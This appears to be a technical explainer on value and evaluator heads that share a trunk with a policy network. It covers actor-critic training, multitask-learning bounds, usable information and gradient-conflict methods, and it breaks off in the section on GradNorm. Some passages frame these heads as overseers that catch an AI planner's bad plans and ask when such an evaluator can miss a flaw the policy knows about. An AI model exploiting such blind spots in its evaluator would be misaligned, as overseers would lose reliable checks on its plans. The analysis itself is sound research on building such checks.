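# Evaluator heads on a shared network: can they use what the policy knows?

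## What a shared trunk and an evaluator head are

An evaluator head is a small set of final layers that evaluates a state, a plan or an answer, attached to a neural network that also chooses actions. In some board-game programs, one network uses the same internal calculation to propose a move and estimate the chance of winning. Developers of robot controllers and language models also use this arrangement. The layers that both outputs depend on form the *shared trunk* (called the "backbone" or "encoder" in many papers), and each *head* turns the trunk's output into one kind of result, such as a move or a score.

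Sharing saves memory and computation. It may also let each objective benefit from features trained by the other, which *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) describes as the main advantage of the design. If so, a network that has learned to act well should need little extra training to judge well. This matters for more than efficiency where people would rely on the evaluator head to catch bad plans, as in alignment researcher Paul Christiano's design, in which an AI planner and its supervisor are two heads on one model.

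### Features, policies and critics

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a long list of numbers, called the network's *hidden state* at that layer. A language model has a hidden state for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. *Features* are the hidden-state values that a head receives, or patterns in those values that track something about the world, such as whether a door is open.

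The vocabulary for acting comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In the standard setting, which Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lay out, an agent in state $s_t$ picks an action $a_t$ and receives a number, the reward $r_t$. Its *policy* $\pi$, also known as the actor, is the rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The return adds up the rewards from step $t$ onward:

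$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, can give later rewards less weight. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent keeps following $\pi$. Fix the first action as $a$ and the same expectation becomes the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$. The *advantage* is the difference, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$: how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. One complete attempt at a task is a *rollout*.

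All of this carries over to language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token, and the policy as the model itself. The reward is typically zero until the end, when a checker or a learned reward model scores the whole response.

A *critic*, or value function, is an evaluator trained to predict the return. Suppose a policy solves a problem in 70% of its attempts, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. An accurate critic outputs 0.7 at the start. A successful rollout then has an estimated advantage of 0.3 and a failed one −0.7, so training makes the actions in the successful rollout more likely and those in the failed one less likely. Bista's description of the critic in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) as a measuring instrument, not a second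 agent, is roughly correct.

Unlike a critic, a *verifier* judges whether a given answer is correct, which does not depend on who wrote it. The right output for a critic does depend on the policy, because a better policy gets more reward from the same starting point. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* that a reward model can stay fixed throughout training, while the critic needs an update after each batch of rollouts.

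Researchers also attach evaluators to trained networks by fitting a *probe*, a small and often linear model, to the hidden states while leaving the network unchanged. For example, in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) fit a linear regression that predicts how often a language model will solve a prompt. Its inputs are hidden states from one fixed layer, averaged over the last tokens of the prompt and of the language model's reasoning, and a few statistics on the language model's uncertainty about each token.

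### How the two outputs train together

An *actor-critic* agent learns a policy and a critic at once. The trunk $\phi_\eta$ turns an observation $o$ into features $z = \phi_\eta(o)$. A policy head $f_\omega$ turns $z$ into action probabilities, and a value head $\hat v_\xi$ turns $z$ into a predicted return. The subscripts $\eta$, $\omega$ and $\xi$ denote the weights of the trunk, policy head and value head, respectively. This notation is from *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025).

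Training repeats a short cycle. The agent collects rollouts with its current policy, the training program computes an advantage estimate $\hat A_t$ and a target return $\hat R_t$ for each step, and an optimizer then adjusts the weights to reduce a joint loss:

$$L(\eta,\omega,\xi) = L_{\text{policy}}(\eta,\omega) + c\,L_{\text{value}}(\eta,\xi)$$

$$L_{\text{policy}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\hat A_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right], \qquad L_{\text{value}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[(V(s_t)-\hat R_t)^2\right]$$

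Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the widely used algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limits how far each update can move the policy and adds a bonus for varied actions. Neither change affects which weights belong to which term. The gradients, which tell the optimizer how to move each group, are:

$$\nabla_\omega L = \nabla_\omega L_{\text{policy}}, \qquad \nabla_\xi L = c\,\nabla_\xi L_{\text{value}}, \qquad \nabla_\eta L = \nabla_\eta L_{\text{policy}} + c\,\nabla_\eta L_{\text{value}}$$

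So each head is trained on one loss, and the trunk is trained on both. When the two losses' gradients on the trunk point in opposing directions, a step that helps one task harms the other. This is called *gradient interference*. The coefficient $c$ scales the critic's gradient on the trunk. Schulman and colleagues note that $c$ is irrelevant when the policy and the value function share no weights, as in their robotics experiments.

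A linear value head makes the pull on the trunk easy to see. Write $V = w \cdot z + b$. For one step of one rollout,

$$\frac{\partial (cL_{\text{value}})}{\partial w} = c\,(V-\hat R)\,z, \qquad \frac{\partial (cL_{\text{value}})}{\partial z} = c\,(V-\hat R)\,w$$

If the critic predicted 0.7 and the attempt failed, the error $V - \hat R$ is 0.7 in both expressions. The head's weights move in proportion to the features, but the features are pushed only along $w$, and only weakly if $w$ is small. Training programs commonly clip gradients, shrinking all of them together when their combined size is too large. A new head with large gradients can trigger this clipping and so shrink the already small updates to the layers beneath it. *S3AC* (2026), a method for training critics on language-model reasoning, addresses this problem.

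A *stop-gradient*, or detaching, lets a number pass forward through the network but blocks the gradient that would flow back. Actor-critic code uses it in two places that are easy to confuse. Bista stresses the routine use, in which the policy loss treats $\hat A_t$ as a fixed number so that it doesn't also train the critic. The optional use blocks the gradient from the value head to the trunk. This removes the term $c\,\nabla_\eta L_{\text{value}}$, so the value head still uses the trunk's features, but its loss no longer changes them.

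### The main wirings

| Wiring | Weights the policy loss changes | Weights the evaluator's loss changes | Extra weights for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shared trunk | Trunk and policy head | Trunk and value head | One head |
| Shared trunk with stop-gradient | Trunk and policy head | Value head only | One head |
| Separate networks | Policy network | Critic network | A second network |
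| Separate critic copied from the policy | Policy network | Critic's head, and its trunk unless frozen | A second network |
| One language model prompted to act, then to judge | All weights | All weights | None |

A value head needs far less memory than a separate critic network. Besta and colleagues count about four stored numbers for each weight in training: the weight, its gradient and two running averages kept by the common Adam optimizer. A policy with 7 billion weights therefore needs about 28 billion stored numbers, and a critic of equal size needs another 28 billion. A linear value head on hidden states of 4,096 numbers, for example, adds only about 4,096 weights. Both kinds of training also store intermediate activations, so the actual totals are higher.

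**Fully shared trunk.** Mnih and colleagues typically used one network for both the policy and the value estimate, sharing every layer except the two outputs. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, still describes a single network with two heads as common practice. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), which concerns models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, a three-layer value head takes as input the policy's hidden vector at the first action token. A critic with its own trunk took 83% more GPU memory. The value head can use information from other layers or tokens only if the trunk carries it into that vector.

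**Shared trunk with stop-gradient.** The evaluator reads the same vector and uses the same amount of memory, but its gradient does not update the trunk. *ADAPT* (2026), a navigation system for industrial robots, uses this design to avoid duplicating a resource-intensive trunk while keeping an unsettled critic from disturbing the policy. The block can also be temporary. Cobbe and colleagues describe a single-network version of their method that detaches the value gradient while the policy trains, then lets it reach the trunk in a separate phase. Besta and colleagues mention another compromise, in which the two tasks share only the lower layers.

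**Separate networks.** The critic receives the same observations or text as the policy but none of its hidden states, so it must work out for itself whatever the policy has already worked out. In return, developers can choose the critic's size and learning rate freely. *T1* (2026), which trains agents that operate a computer terminal, uses a full-size critic with the same architecture as the policy, except that a single-number value head replaces the layer that predicts tokens. *SPPO* (2026) pairs a policy of 7 billion weights with a critic of 1.5 billion. By the count above, this critic adds about 6 billion stored numbers, compared with 28 billion for one as large as the policy.

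**A separate critic copied from the policy** inherits the policy's knowledge at the time of copying, and the two are then trained separately. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) starts its critic from a copy of the policy's trunk, adds a value head and trains both on the policy's own rollouts. Once the policy begins to improve, the critic's trunk stays frozen and only its head keeps learning. The critic therefore evaluates a changing policy using features learned before the change, but freezing the trunk saves memory because frozen weights need no gradients or running averages.

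**One language model prompted twice.** A single language model can act as both policy and evaluator, without a separate head. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) prompts one set of weights to act, to describe possible futures, and to summarize those futures in a written evaluation of an action. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) gives a model its own solution and rewards it for correctly judging whether the solution is right. *$V_1$* (2026) combines generating and judging solutions in an objective much like the joint loss, $J = J_{\text{Gen}} + \lambda J_{\text{PairVerif}}$, where the second term rewards accurate scores for pairs of the model's own solutions. Judging requires extra computation because it takes another pass through the model.

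The prompt determines what such a judge can use. A standard language model computes the hidden states at each token from that token and the ones before it. If the request to judge comes after the full transcript and the weights have not changed, the model can use the same hidden states as when it wrote the text. If the prompt contains only the finished answer, the model can't use anything it computed along the way but left out of that answer, unless it recomputes it.

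### A plan that will fail, and a head that approves it

Suppose a language-model agent plans to move a company's records to a new database. Step three deletes an old table, and step seven reads from it. The written plan never mentions the clash. But when the model writes the code for step seven, it adds an error handler for a missing table, so something in its computation tracks that the table will be gone. Its evaluator head gives the plan a 90% chance of success. The evaluation could have gone wrong in four places, and each raises a separate question.

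The error handler does not prove that the knowledge was in the shared features when the head gave its score. The model may add an error handler whenever it reads from a table, or it may have detected the clash only at step seven, after the head had scored. Probing a frozen policy directly tests whether the features contain the knowledge. Garcin and colleagues use a related measure, mutual information, which quantifies how much the features reveal about the value without depending on a particular head.

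*Can a small head read it?* Let $x_1$ be 1 if the plan deletes the old table and 0 if not, and let $x_2$ be 1 if the plan restores a copy and 0 if not. Deleting without restoring leaves step seven with nothing to read, and restoring without deleting creates duplicate records, so the plan fails when exactly one of the two is 1. A linear head computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$. Its scores for the two failing cases add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b$, and so do its scores for the two working cases, so no choice of weights can score both failing plans below both working ones, even though the two features determine whether the plan fails. A head with one more layer could separate them. Theory on when one set of features can serve two tasks is relevant here, as are comparisons between linear and larger probes.

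*Does training lead the head to read it?* The head may not learn to use the information if plans with this flaw were rare in the training data, or if tidy formatting predicted success well enough. If human graders overlooked the same clash, a head that correctly predicts their approval will still misjudge the plan. The cleanest test compares the trained head with a probe fitted afterwards to the same features. If the probe does better, the features contained usable information that the head didn't use. Gradient measurements can show whether the policy's training interferes with the head, and controlled comparisons of shared and separate networks show whether sharing helps overall. A comparison with an outside evaluator tests for *privileged access*, which is information about a model's own behaviour that is available from its internal states but not to an outside observer of the same text.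 Studies of models judging their own work address the same question for designs without a separate head.

An accurate head may not settle all three questions, because its accuracy may depend little on what the policy learned. If the trunk is fully shared, the evaluator's own loss may have trained the knowledge into it. A stop-gradient rules this out by preventing that loss from updating the trunk.

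A readout may become less accurate as the policy keeps learning, for two reasons. The features may change, so that a fixed $w$ no longer picks out what it used to, and a critic's target moves as the policy's success rate changes. Only repeated measurements during training can detect this loss of accuracy, and some scores can miss it. Many studies report AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random correct case above a random incorrect one, with 0.5 as chance level. A head that drifted until it rated every plan 0.2 too high would keep the same AUROC. Choi and colleagues plan for drift by refitting their probe at every training step on recent rollouts. Comparing such a probe with a copy that is never refitted would show how quickly the old readout loses accuracy.

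## Theory: when one set of features can serve two tasks

In *multitask learning*, one network trains on several prediction tasks at once, usually through a shared trunk with a head for each task. An actor-critic agent with a fully shared trunk is a two-task example. Most of the theory concerns prediction from a fixed set of labelled examples, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning changes the data it learns from. The theory is still useful here because it explains what two tasks must have in common for sharing to help, and why a small head may be unable to extract information that the trunk's features contain.

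### Why learning tasks together can help

In *Multitask Learning* (1997), Caruana trained small networks to steer along simulated roads. The input was one row of 32 pixels from an image of the road. Some networks predicted only the steering direction. Others also predicted eight quantities such as the positions of the road's edges and the brightness of its surface. The extra outputs cut the steering error by 16% relative to the best single-task network and by 28% relative to the average one, although both kinds of network trained on the same images.

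Caruana shuffled the extra labels among the images to test whether their content mattered. The network still had as many outputs to learn, but the extra ones were now unrelated to the image, and the network lost its advantage. The same happened with networks that located doorknobs in camera images and networks that estimated pneumonia patients' risk of death.

Caruana describes several ways related tasks help each other, two of which matter for evaluators. One is *data amplification*. If two tasks need the same feature and their labels contain independent noise, training on both averages out some of the noise, so the network learns the feature more accurately. The other is *eavesdropping*, in which a feature is easy to learn from one task but hard to learn from another, perhaps because the second task's labels are noisier. Once the trunk has learned the feature from the first task, the second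 task's head can use it.

Evaluator heads mostly rely on eavesdropping. Suppose a language model has learned from large amounts of code to track which variables a program has defined. A head that predicts whether a program will run needs this feature, and could hardly learn it from a few thousand pass-or-fail labels alone. Data amplification probably helps an actor and a critic less, because they learn from the same rollouts, so the noise in their training signals is not independent. A lucky rollout raises both the policy's advantage estimate and the critic's target.

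### Separating the cost of the trunk from the cost of a head

Theorists measure the benefit of sharing features by how many training examples it saves. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) shows that when $T$ related tasks share their features, the number of examples needed per task is proportional to $a + b/T$. The term $a$ is the number of examples a task would need if the right features were already known, and $b$ measures how many different sets of features the trunk could represent. If $a$ is 100 and $b$ is 10,000, a task on its own needs about 10,100 examples, two tasks need about 5,100 each, and a hundred tasks need about 200 each.

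In *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015), the bound on the average error across tasks has the same division. The part due to the trunk shrinks as the number of tasks grows, but the part due to the heads shrinks only with more examples per task, because each head's weights are learned only from its own task's data.

A bound from Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, is closer to the case of an evaluator added to a trained policy. Their procedure trains a trunk on $T$ tasks with $n$ examples each. It then freezes the trunk and fits a head for a new task on $m$ fresh examples, which is also how researchers fit a probe. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they show that

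$$\text{excess error} \;\lesssim\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal H)+T\,C(\mathcal F)}{nT}}}_{\text{learning the trunk}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal F)}{m}}}_{\text{learning the new head}}$$

The excess error is how much worse the new head does than the ideal trunk and head would. $C(\mathcal H)$ and $C(\mathcal F)$ measure the complexity of the trunk and of a head, which in simple models is roughly the number of adjustable weights. The quantity $\nu$ measures how diverse the training tasks are.

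Suppose the trunk has a complexity of 1,000,000 and a head has a complexity of 1,000. With a good trunk in place, the number of examples needed to reach a given error is proportional to 1,000. If the new task is learned from scratch, that number is proportional to 1,001,000, about a thousand times as large. This is the theoretical case for giving an evaluator the policy's features.

The bound describes how the need for data scales, but one of the constants in the full theorem is 4,096, so it isn't a guide to how many examples a particular network needs. Caruana had already objected in 1997 that the worst-case bounds of the time were too loose to guarantee that extra tasks would help.

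### What the bounds assume

Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that a common representation exists, meaning that some trunk of the chosen type gives the right answer on every task, including the new one, once it has the right head for that task. Maurer and colleagues don't need this assumption, but their guarantee is weaker. They show only that the learned network comes close to the best possible shared trunk. If no shared trunk suits both tasks, the network can meet that guarantee and still do poorly on at least one of them.

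Tripuraneni and colleagues also assume that all tasks draw their inputs from one fixed distribution. An actor and a critic train on the same states at any given moment, but the agent reaches different states as the policy improves, so features that were good enough for early rollouts may not be good enough later.

The most important assumption for evaluators is diversity, which means that the heads that train the trunk must between them use every component of the ideal features. The trunk learns only through these heads, so if none of them uses a component, the training data cannot distinguish a trunk that has it from one that lacks it. A new task that depends on that component then gets no help from the trunk.

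For linear heads, $\nu$ has a concrete meaning. Write each training head's weights as a vector $\alpha_j$, and take the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\alpha_j\alpha_j^\top$. This number is small when the heads make little use of some direction in feature space, and zero when they make no use of it. Suppose that there are two ideal features and that a policy head uses only one of them, with weights $(1, 0)$. Then

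$$\alpha\alpha^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

whose smallest eigenvalue is 0. The factor $1/\nu$ is infinite, and the bound guarantees nothing for an evaluator that needs the other feature. If a value head with weights $(0, 3)$ helps to train the trunk, the average becomes a diagonal matrix with entries 0.5 and 4.5, and the smallest eigenvalue rises to 0.5. With a stop-gradient, only the policy head counts.

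A policy head with many outputs covers more directions than one with a single output. A language model's head scores tens of thousands of next tokens, and learning to predict varied text probably comes much closer to meeting the diversity condition than learning to choose among a few joystick moves.

Letting the evaluator train the trunk makes the missing direction learnable, but it may not reduce the amount of data needed to learn it. *The Geometry of Multitask Learning* (Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe, 2026) proves that the least-used direction determines how accurately a method can recover the shared features. In one of its examples, $T-1$ linear tasks all depend on one direction and a single task depends on another. With $d$ inputs and $n$ examples per task, the error in recovering the shared features is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, provided that $T$ is not much larger than $n$. This rate does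 not depend on the number of tasks, and one task alone would achieve the same rate. So if the value of a state depends on something that does not affect the choice of action, the trunk must learn it from the critic's own data, and sharing does not reduce how much of that data is needed.

Having only two tasks is a further limitation. For a linear trunk with $k$ features shared by $T$ tasks, *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning with Shared Linear Representation* (2026) gives an error of order $dk/(nT)$ for joint training. Learning each task separately gives $d/n$, so joint training has the advantage when there are more tasks than features. If an actor and a critic count as two tasks, they don't meet this condition when the trunk has two or more features. The theorem therefore doesn't show that they benefit from sharing, although they may.

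### One feature, two targets

A small example shows what happens when a trunk lacks room for both tasks. Let the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The trunk can compute a single feature, a mixture of the two inputs set by an angle $\varphi$:

$$z = x_1\cos\varphi + x_2\sin\varphi$$

The policy head has to predict $x_1$, and the value head has to predict $3x_2$. Each head multiplies $z$ by one number. The best multiplier for the policy head is $\cos\varphi$, which leaves a mean squared error of $1-\cos^2\varphi = \sin^2\varphi$. The best multiplier for the value head is $3\sin\varphi$, which leaves $9-9\sin^2\varphi = 9\cos^2\varphi$. With weight $c$ on the value error (here without the factor of ½ in the joint loss given earlier), the total is

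$$L(\varphi) = \sin^2\varphi + 9c\cos^2\varphi = 1 + (9c-1)\cos^2\varphi$$

If $9c$ is greater than 1, the total is lowest when $\cos^2\varphi = 0$. The feature is then $x_2$ alone, and the policy head can do no better than predict the average. If $9c$ is less than 1, the total is lowest when $\cos^2\varphi = 1$. The feature is then $x_1$ alone, and the value head can do no better than predict the average.

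| Trunk | Weight on value error | Best features | Policy error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | $c$ below 1/9 | $x_1$ | 0 | 9 |
| One feature | $c$ above 1/9 | $x_2$ | 1 | 0 |
| Two features | Any positive $c$ | $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0 | 0 |

As $c$ changes, the best feature switches abruptly from one task's to the other's at $c = 1/9$, where every angle gives the same total. A feature at 45 degrees would halve both of the worst errors, to 0.5 and 4.5, but no value of $c$ makes it the single best choice. The slope of the total is $(1-9c)\sin 2\varphi$. The policy contributes $\sin 2\varphi$ and the value task contributes $-9c\sin 2\varphi$. These have opposite signs at every angle between 0 and 90 degrees, so the two gradients interfere.

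The threshold also depends on the units of reward. With $c = 0.05$, $9c$ is 0.45 and the policy task gets the feature. Doubling the rewards changes the value target to $6x_2$ and its error to $36\cos^2\varphi$. Since $36c$ is 1.8, the value task then gets the feature. Something similar can happen in the real joint loss, because doubling all rewards doubles the policy term, which is proportional to the advantage, but quadruples the value term, which is a squared error.

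Adding a second feature removes the conflict. The trunk can compute both $x_1$ and $x_2$, each head can read the one it needs, and both errors fall to zero whatever the weight. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule for linear networks. Every task can reach its own best error at the same time if there are at least as many shared features as tasks, but the tasks compete if there are fewer. The paper also shows that with three tasks and one feature, there can be balanced compromises that no weighted sum of the losses will reach.

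With a stop-gradient, the policy loss alone sets the angle, so a single feature becomes $x_1$ and the value head is left with an error of 9, however long it trains. A second feature helps only if something makes it depend on $x_2$. Almost any second mixture would do when there are two inputs, because the value head could subtract the part due to $x_1$, but with thousands of inputs, a feature that no loss has trained would contain very little about any particular one. The experiments on video-game agents address whether actors and critics really need such different features.

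### Negative transfer in larger networks

*Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) calls it *positive transfer* when adding a second task to training makes a network better at the first, and *negative transfer* when it makes the network worse. In the one-feature example, transfer to the policy is negative when $c$ is above 1/9, because the policy would have an error of 0 if it were trained alone.

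Wu and colleagues show that, in their linear model, a trunk with as many features as tasks can store each task's solution separately. The tasks then no longer interfere, but training on one no longer improves the others, so a task with little data overfits just as it would alone. Wu and colleagues conclude that a designer has to limit the trunk's capacity to get any transfer.

In Caruana's experiments, by contrast, some multitask networks outperformed the corresponding single-task networks despite being larger than all of them put together. The results probably differ because Wu and colleagues analyse the best solution of a linear model, whereas gradient training of a nonlinear network tends to reuse features even when the network has room for separate ones. Caruana also trained one network on 120 artificial functions and measured which units of its shared layer each output relied on. Outputs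 for more closely related functions relied more on the same units, and outputs for functions with no variables in common tended to use different ones. These experiments seem a better guide to large networks than the linear result, although the shared layer had only 64 units, far fewer than a modern trunk.

Tasks can also interfere because their data differ. Wu and colleagues constructed two linear tasks whose correct weights were nearly identical (a cosine similarity of 0.96) but whose inputs varied mainly along different directions. Training on one task worsened performance on the other until the first task had many examples. A critic avoids this problem if it trains on the policy's own rollouts, but a verifier that trains on answers from other models may still have it.

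More data does not always solve the problem either. Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, consider a learner that receives many datasets without being told which are informative. They prove that, in general, it cannot match a learner that is told, no matter how many examples each dataset contains, even if the same classifier is best for all of them. Their proof requires the number of datasets to grow exponentially with the number of examples per dataset, so it does not directly apply to a network with two heads.

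Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, describes negative transfer as a shortage of room in the trunk. Let $Z$ be the trunk's features, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ the correct outputs for two tasks, and $C_s$ the most information, in bits, that the features can carry about the input. Writing $I$ for mutual information, Khan's inequality for two tasks is

$$I(Z;Y_1) + I(Z;Y_2) \;\le\; C_s + I(Y_1;Y_2)$$

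Suppose two heads share a trunk that can carry one bit, and the correct output for each head is a fair coin flip. If the flips are independent, the heads need two bits in total, but the trunk can supply only one. If the flips always agree, one bit is enough for both heads. The more the right action and the value depend on the same facts, the less capacity the trunk needs.

Khan tested this by adding small trainable adapters to a language model with frozen weights. The task was to recognise twelve emotions in text. With the same total adapter size, one adapter shared by all twelve labels reached an average AUROC of 0.708, while separate adapters for groups of similar labels reached 0.821. On a set of eight more varied language tasks, the difference was only about 0.01. Limited adapter size can't fully explain the gap on emotions, because making the shared adapter eight times bigger should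 then have helped. Instead, its AUROC went from 0.744 at the smallest size to 0.682 at the largest, where the error margins were wide. The training itself was probably part of the cause.

In a large model, raw capacity is unlikely to limit an evaluator head. A trunk that outputs 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each has room for 65,536 bits, and whether a plan will succeed is a single bit. More likely, training never put the relevant fact into the features, or put it there in a form the head can't read.

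### Information that a small head can use

Mutual information, the measure in Khan's inequality, comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. It doesn't reflect how hard the information is to extract. An encrypted message has high mutual information with its contents because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it.

Shannon's measure also obeys the *data-processing inequality*. If $t$ is any computation on an input $X$, then

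$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

A trunk is such a computation, so its features can't contain more Shannon information about whether a plan will succeed than the input does, and each layer can only preserve or lose that information. By this measure, an evaluator gains nothing by using the trunk's features instead of the raw text.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on who is reading. They fix a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors, for example all linear heads. The remaining uncertainty about $Y$ is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the family can achieve from $X$:

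$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]$$

where $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct answer. $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)$ is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input. *Usable information*, or $\mathcal V$-information, is the reduction in uncertainty that the input makes possible:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

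If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, this equals Shannon's mutual information. For smaller families it does not obey the data-processing inequality, so computation can increase it. For example, decrypting a message adds no Shannon information but greatly increases what an ordinary reader can use.

The database plan from the previous section fails when exactly one of $x_1$ (it deletes a table) and $x_2$ (it restores a copy) is 1. If all four combinations are equally likely, half the plans fail, so the uncertainty about the outcome without any input is one bit. Together $x_1$ and $x_2$ determine the outcome, so their Shannon information about it is also one bit. But the best linear head, with its score converted to a probability by the logistic function, gives every plan a 50% chance of failing, so the usable information for linear heads is zero.

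Suppose one more layer of the trunk computes $x_3 = x_1x_2$, which is 1 only when the plan both deletes and restores. The score $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_3$ is then 1 for every failing plan and 0 for every working one. A linear head can turn this score into probabilities as close to 1 and 0 as we like, so the usable information rises to one bit. The Shannon information is still one bit because $x_3$ follows from $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the extra layer adds only a computation that the linear head can't do itself.

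Policy training makes a fact usable in this way when the fact helps to choose actions, so the resulting features may not suit the evaluator. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) points out that later layers can make information easier to extract. But by the data-processing inequality they can also discard information, and the layers just before the policy head need only keep what affects the next action. A plan's chances may therefore be easier to predict from a middle layer than from the final one. Because information can be present but hard to extract, high mutual information between features and value, the measure that Garcin and colleagues use, doesn't guarantee that a small head can predict the value.

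Value may be especially hard to read off, since it depends on everything that happens after the current state. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs environments in which a simple logic circuit computes the reward but no circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size computes the optimal value. The proof relies on such circuits being unable to take a majority vote over many inputs. Neural networks can do this with a weighted sum and a threshold, so the proof doesn't carry over to them. It does show that a state description can be enough to read off the reward while most of the computation needed for the value remains to be done.

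A larger head can decode facts that a linear one misses, but it needs more labelled plans before anyone can trust what it has decoded. Xu and colleagues prove that one can estimate usable information from a sample, with an error that typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and grows with the complexity of the family $\mathcal V$. The bound of Tripuraneni and colleagues contains the same trade-off in the term $\sqrt{C(\mathcal F)/m}$.

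## Measurements of conflict between training gradients

Algebra showed that the policy and value gradients opposed each other in the one-feature example, but in a network with millions of shared weights, researchers have to measure the opposition during training. The usual measure is the angle between the two gradients. A more direct measure is the change in one loss after a gradient step on the other.

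### The cosine and the change in loss

Let $g_p$ and $g_v$ be the gradients of the policy loss and the value loss with respect to the trunk's weights $\eta$. The cosine between them is

$$\cos(g_p,g_v)=\frac{g_p\cdot g_v}{\|g_p\|\,\|g_v\|}$$

The cosine between the two losses' gradients on the trunk is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are exactly opposed. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when their cosine is negative.

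The other measure is the change in the policy loss after a step of size $\epsilon$ on the value loss alone:

$$\Delta L_p = L_p(\eta-\epsilon g_v)-L_p(\eta)\;\approx\;-\epsilon\,(g_p\cdot g_v)$$

The approximation holds for small steps. The cosine ignores the lengths of the gradients, so it can be strongly negative even when the value gradient is too small to matter. The change in loss accounts for length, and also for the optimizer if the trial step is the one the optimizer would make. Adam, for example, rescales the update to each weight separately, so its steps can point in a different direction from the gradient.

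Suppose a trunk has two weights, with policy gradient $g_p=(1,0)$ and value gradient $g_v=(-2,1)$. The dot product is −2 and the lengths are 1 and about 2.24, so the cosine is about −0.89. With learning rate $\epsilon$, a step on the value loss alone raises the policy loss by about $2\epsilon$. The plain sum of the gradients is $(-1,1)$, and a step against it changes the policy loss by about $-\epsilon\,(1,0)\cdot(-1,1)=+\epsilon$ and the value loss by about $-3\epsilon$, so the total loss falls even though the policy loss rises.

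Reducing the value coefficient $c$ would avoid this. The combined gradient is $(1-2c,\;c)$, and a small descent step along it lowers the policy loss if $c$ is below 0.5 and the value loss if $c$ is above 0.4. A coefficient between 0.4 and 0.5 therefore lowers both losses, although the cosine between the two gradients is still −0.89.

Both measures are noisy because each batch of rollouts gives only an estimate of the true gradient. If each gradient estimate includes independent noise three times as long as the true gradient, a true cosine of −0.89 will appear as roughly −0.09. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018) describes a video-game experiment that required heavy smoothing of the cosine, with a running average that gave each new measurement a weight of only 0.001. An actor and a critic that learn from the same rollouts also share some of their noise, which can raise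 or lower the measured cosine.

### PCGrad, GradNorm and uncertainty weighting

**PCGrad**, the method that Yu and colleagues introduced, changes the gradients only when their dot product is negative. It then removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

$$g_p'=g_p-\frac{g_p\cdot g_v}{\|g_v\|^2}\,g_v,\qquad g_v'=g_v-\frac{g_p\cdot g_v}{\|g_p\|^2}\,g_p$$

In the example, $g_p'=(1,0)+0.4\,(-2,1)=(0.2,\,0.4)$ and $g_v'=(-2,1)+2\,(1,0)=(0,1)$. The optimizer receives their sum, $(0.2,\,1.4)$, and a small step against it lowers both losses.

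With more than two tasks, PCGrad projects each gradient against the others in random order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad depends on this random order to work well, and suggests that removing the conflicting part may therefore not always be right. The order makes no difference with one actor and one critic, but exactly opposed gradients still cancel completely. If $g_v$ were $(-2,0)$, both projections would be zero and the trunk would stop learning.

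**GradNorm**, from Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2018), leaves the directions alone and adjusts the weight $w_i$ on each loss during training. It measures the length $G_i$ of each weighted gradient, usually at the last shared layer, and compares it with a target:

$$G_i=\|\nabla (w_iL_i)\|,\qquad \text{target}_i=\bar G\,r_i^{\alpha}$$

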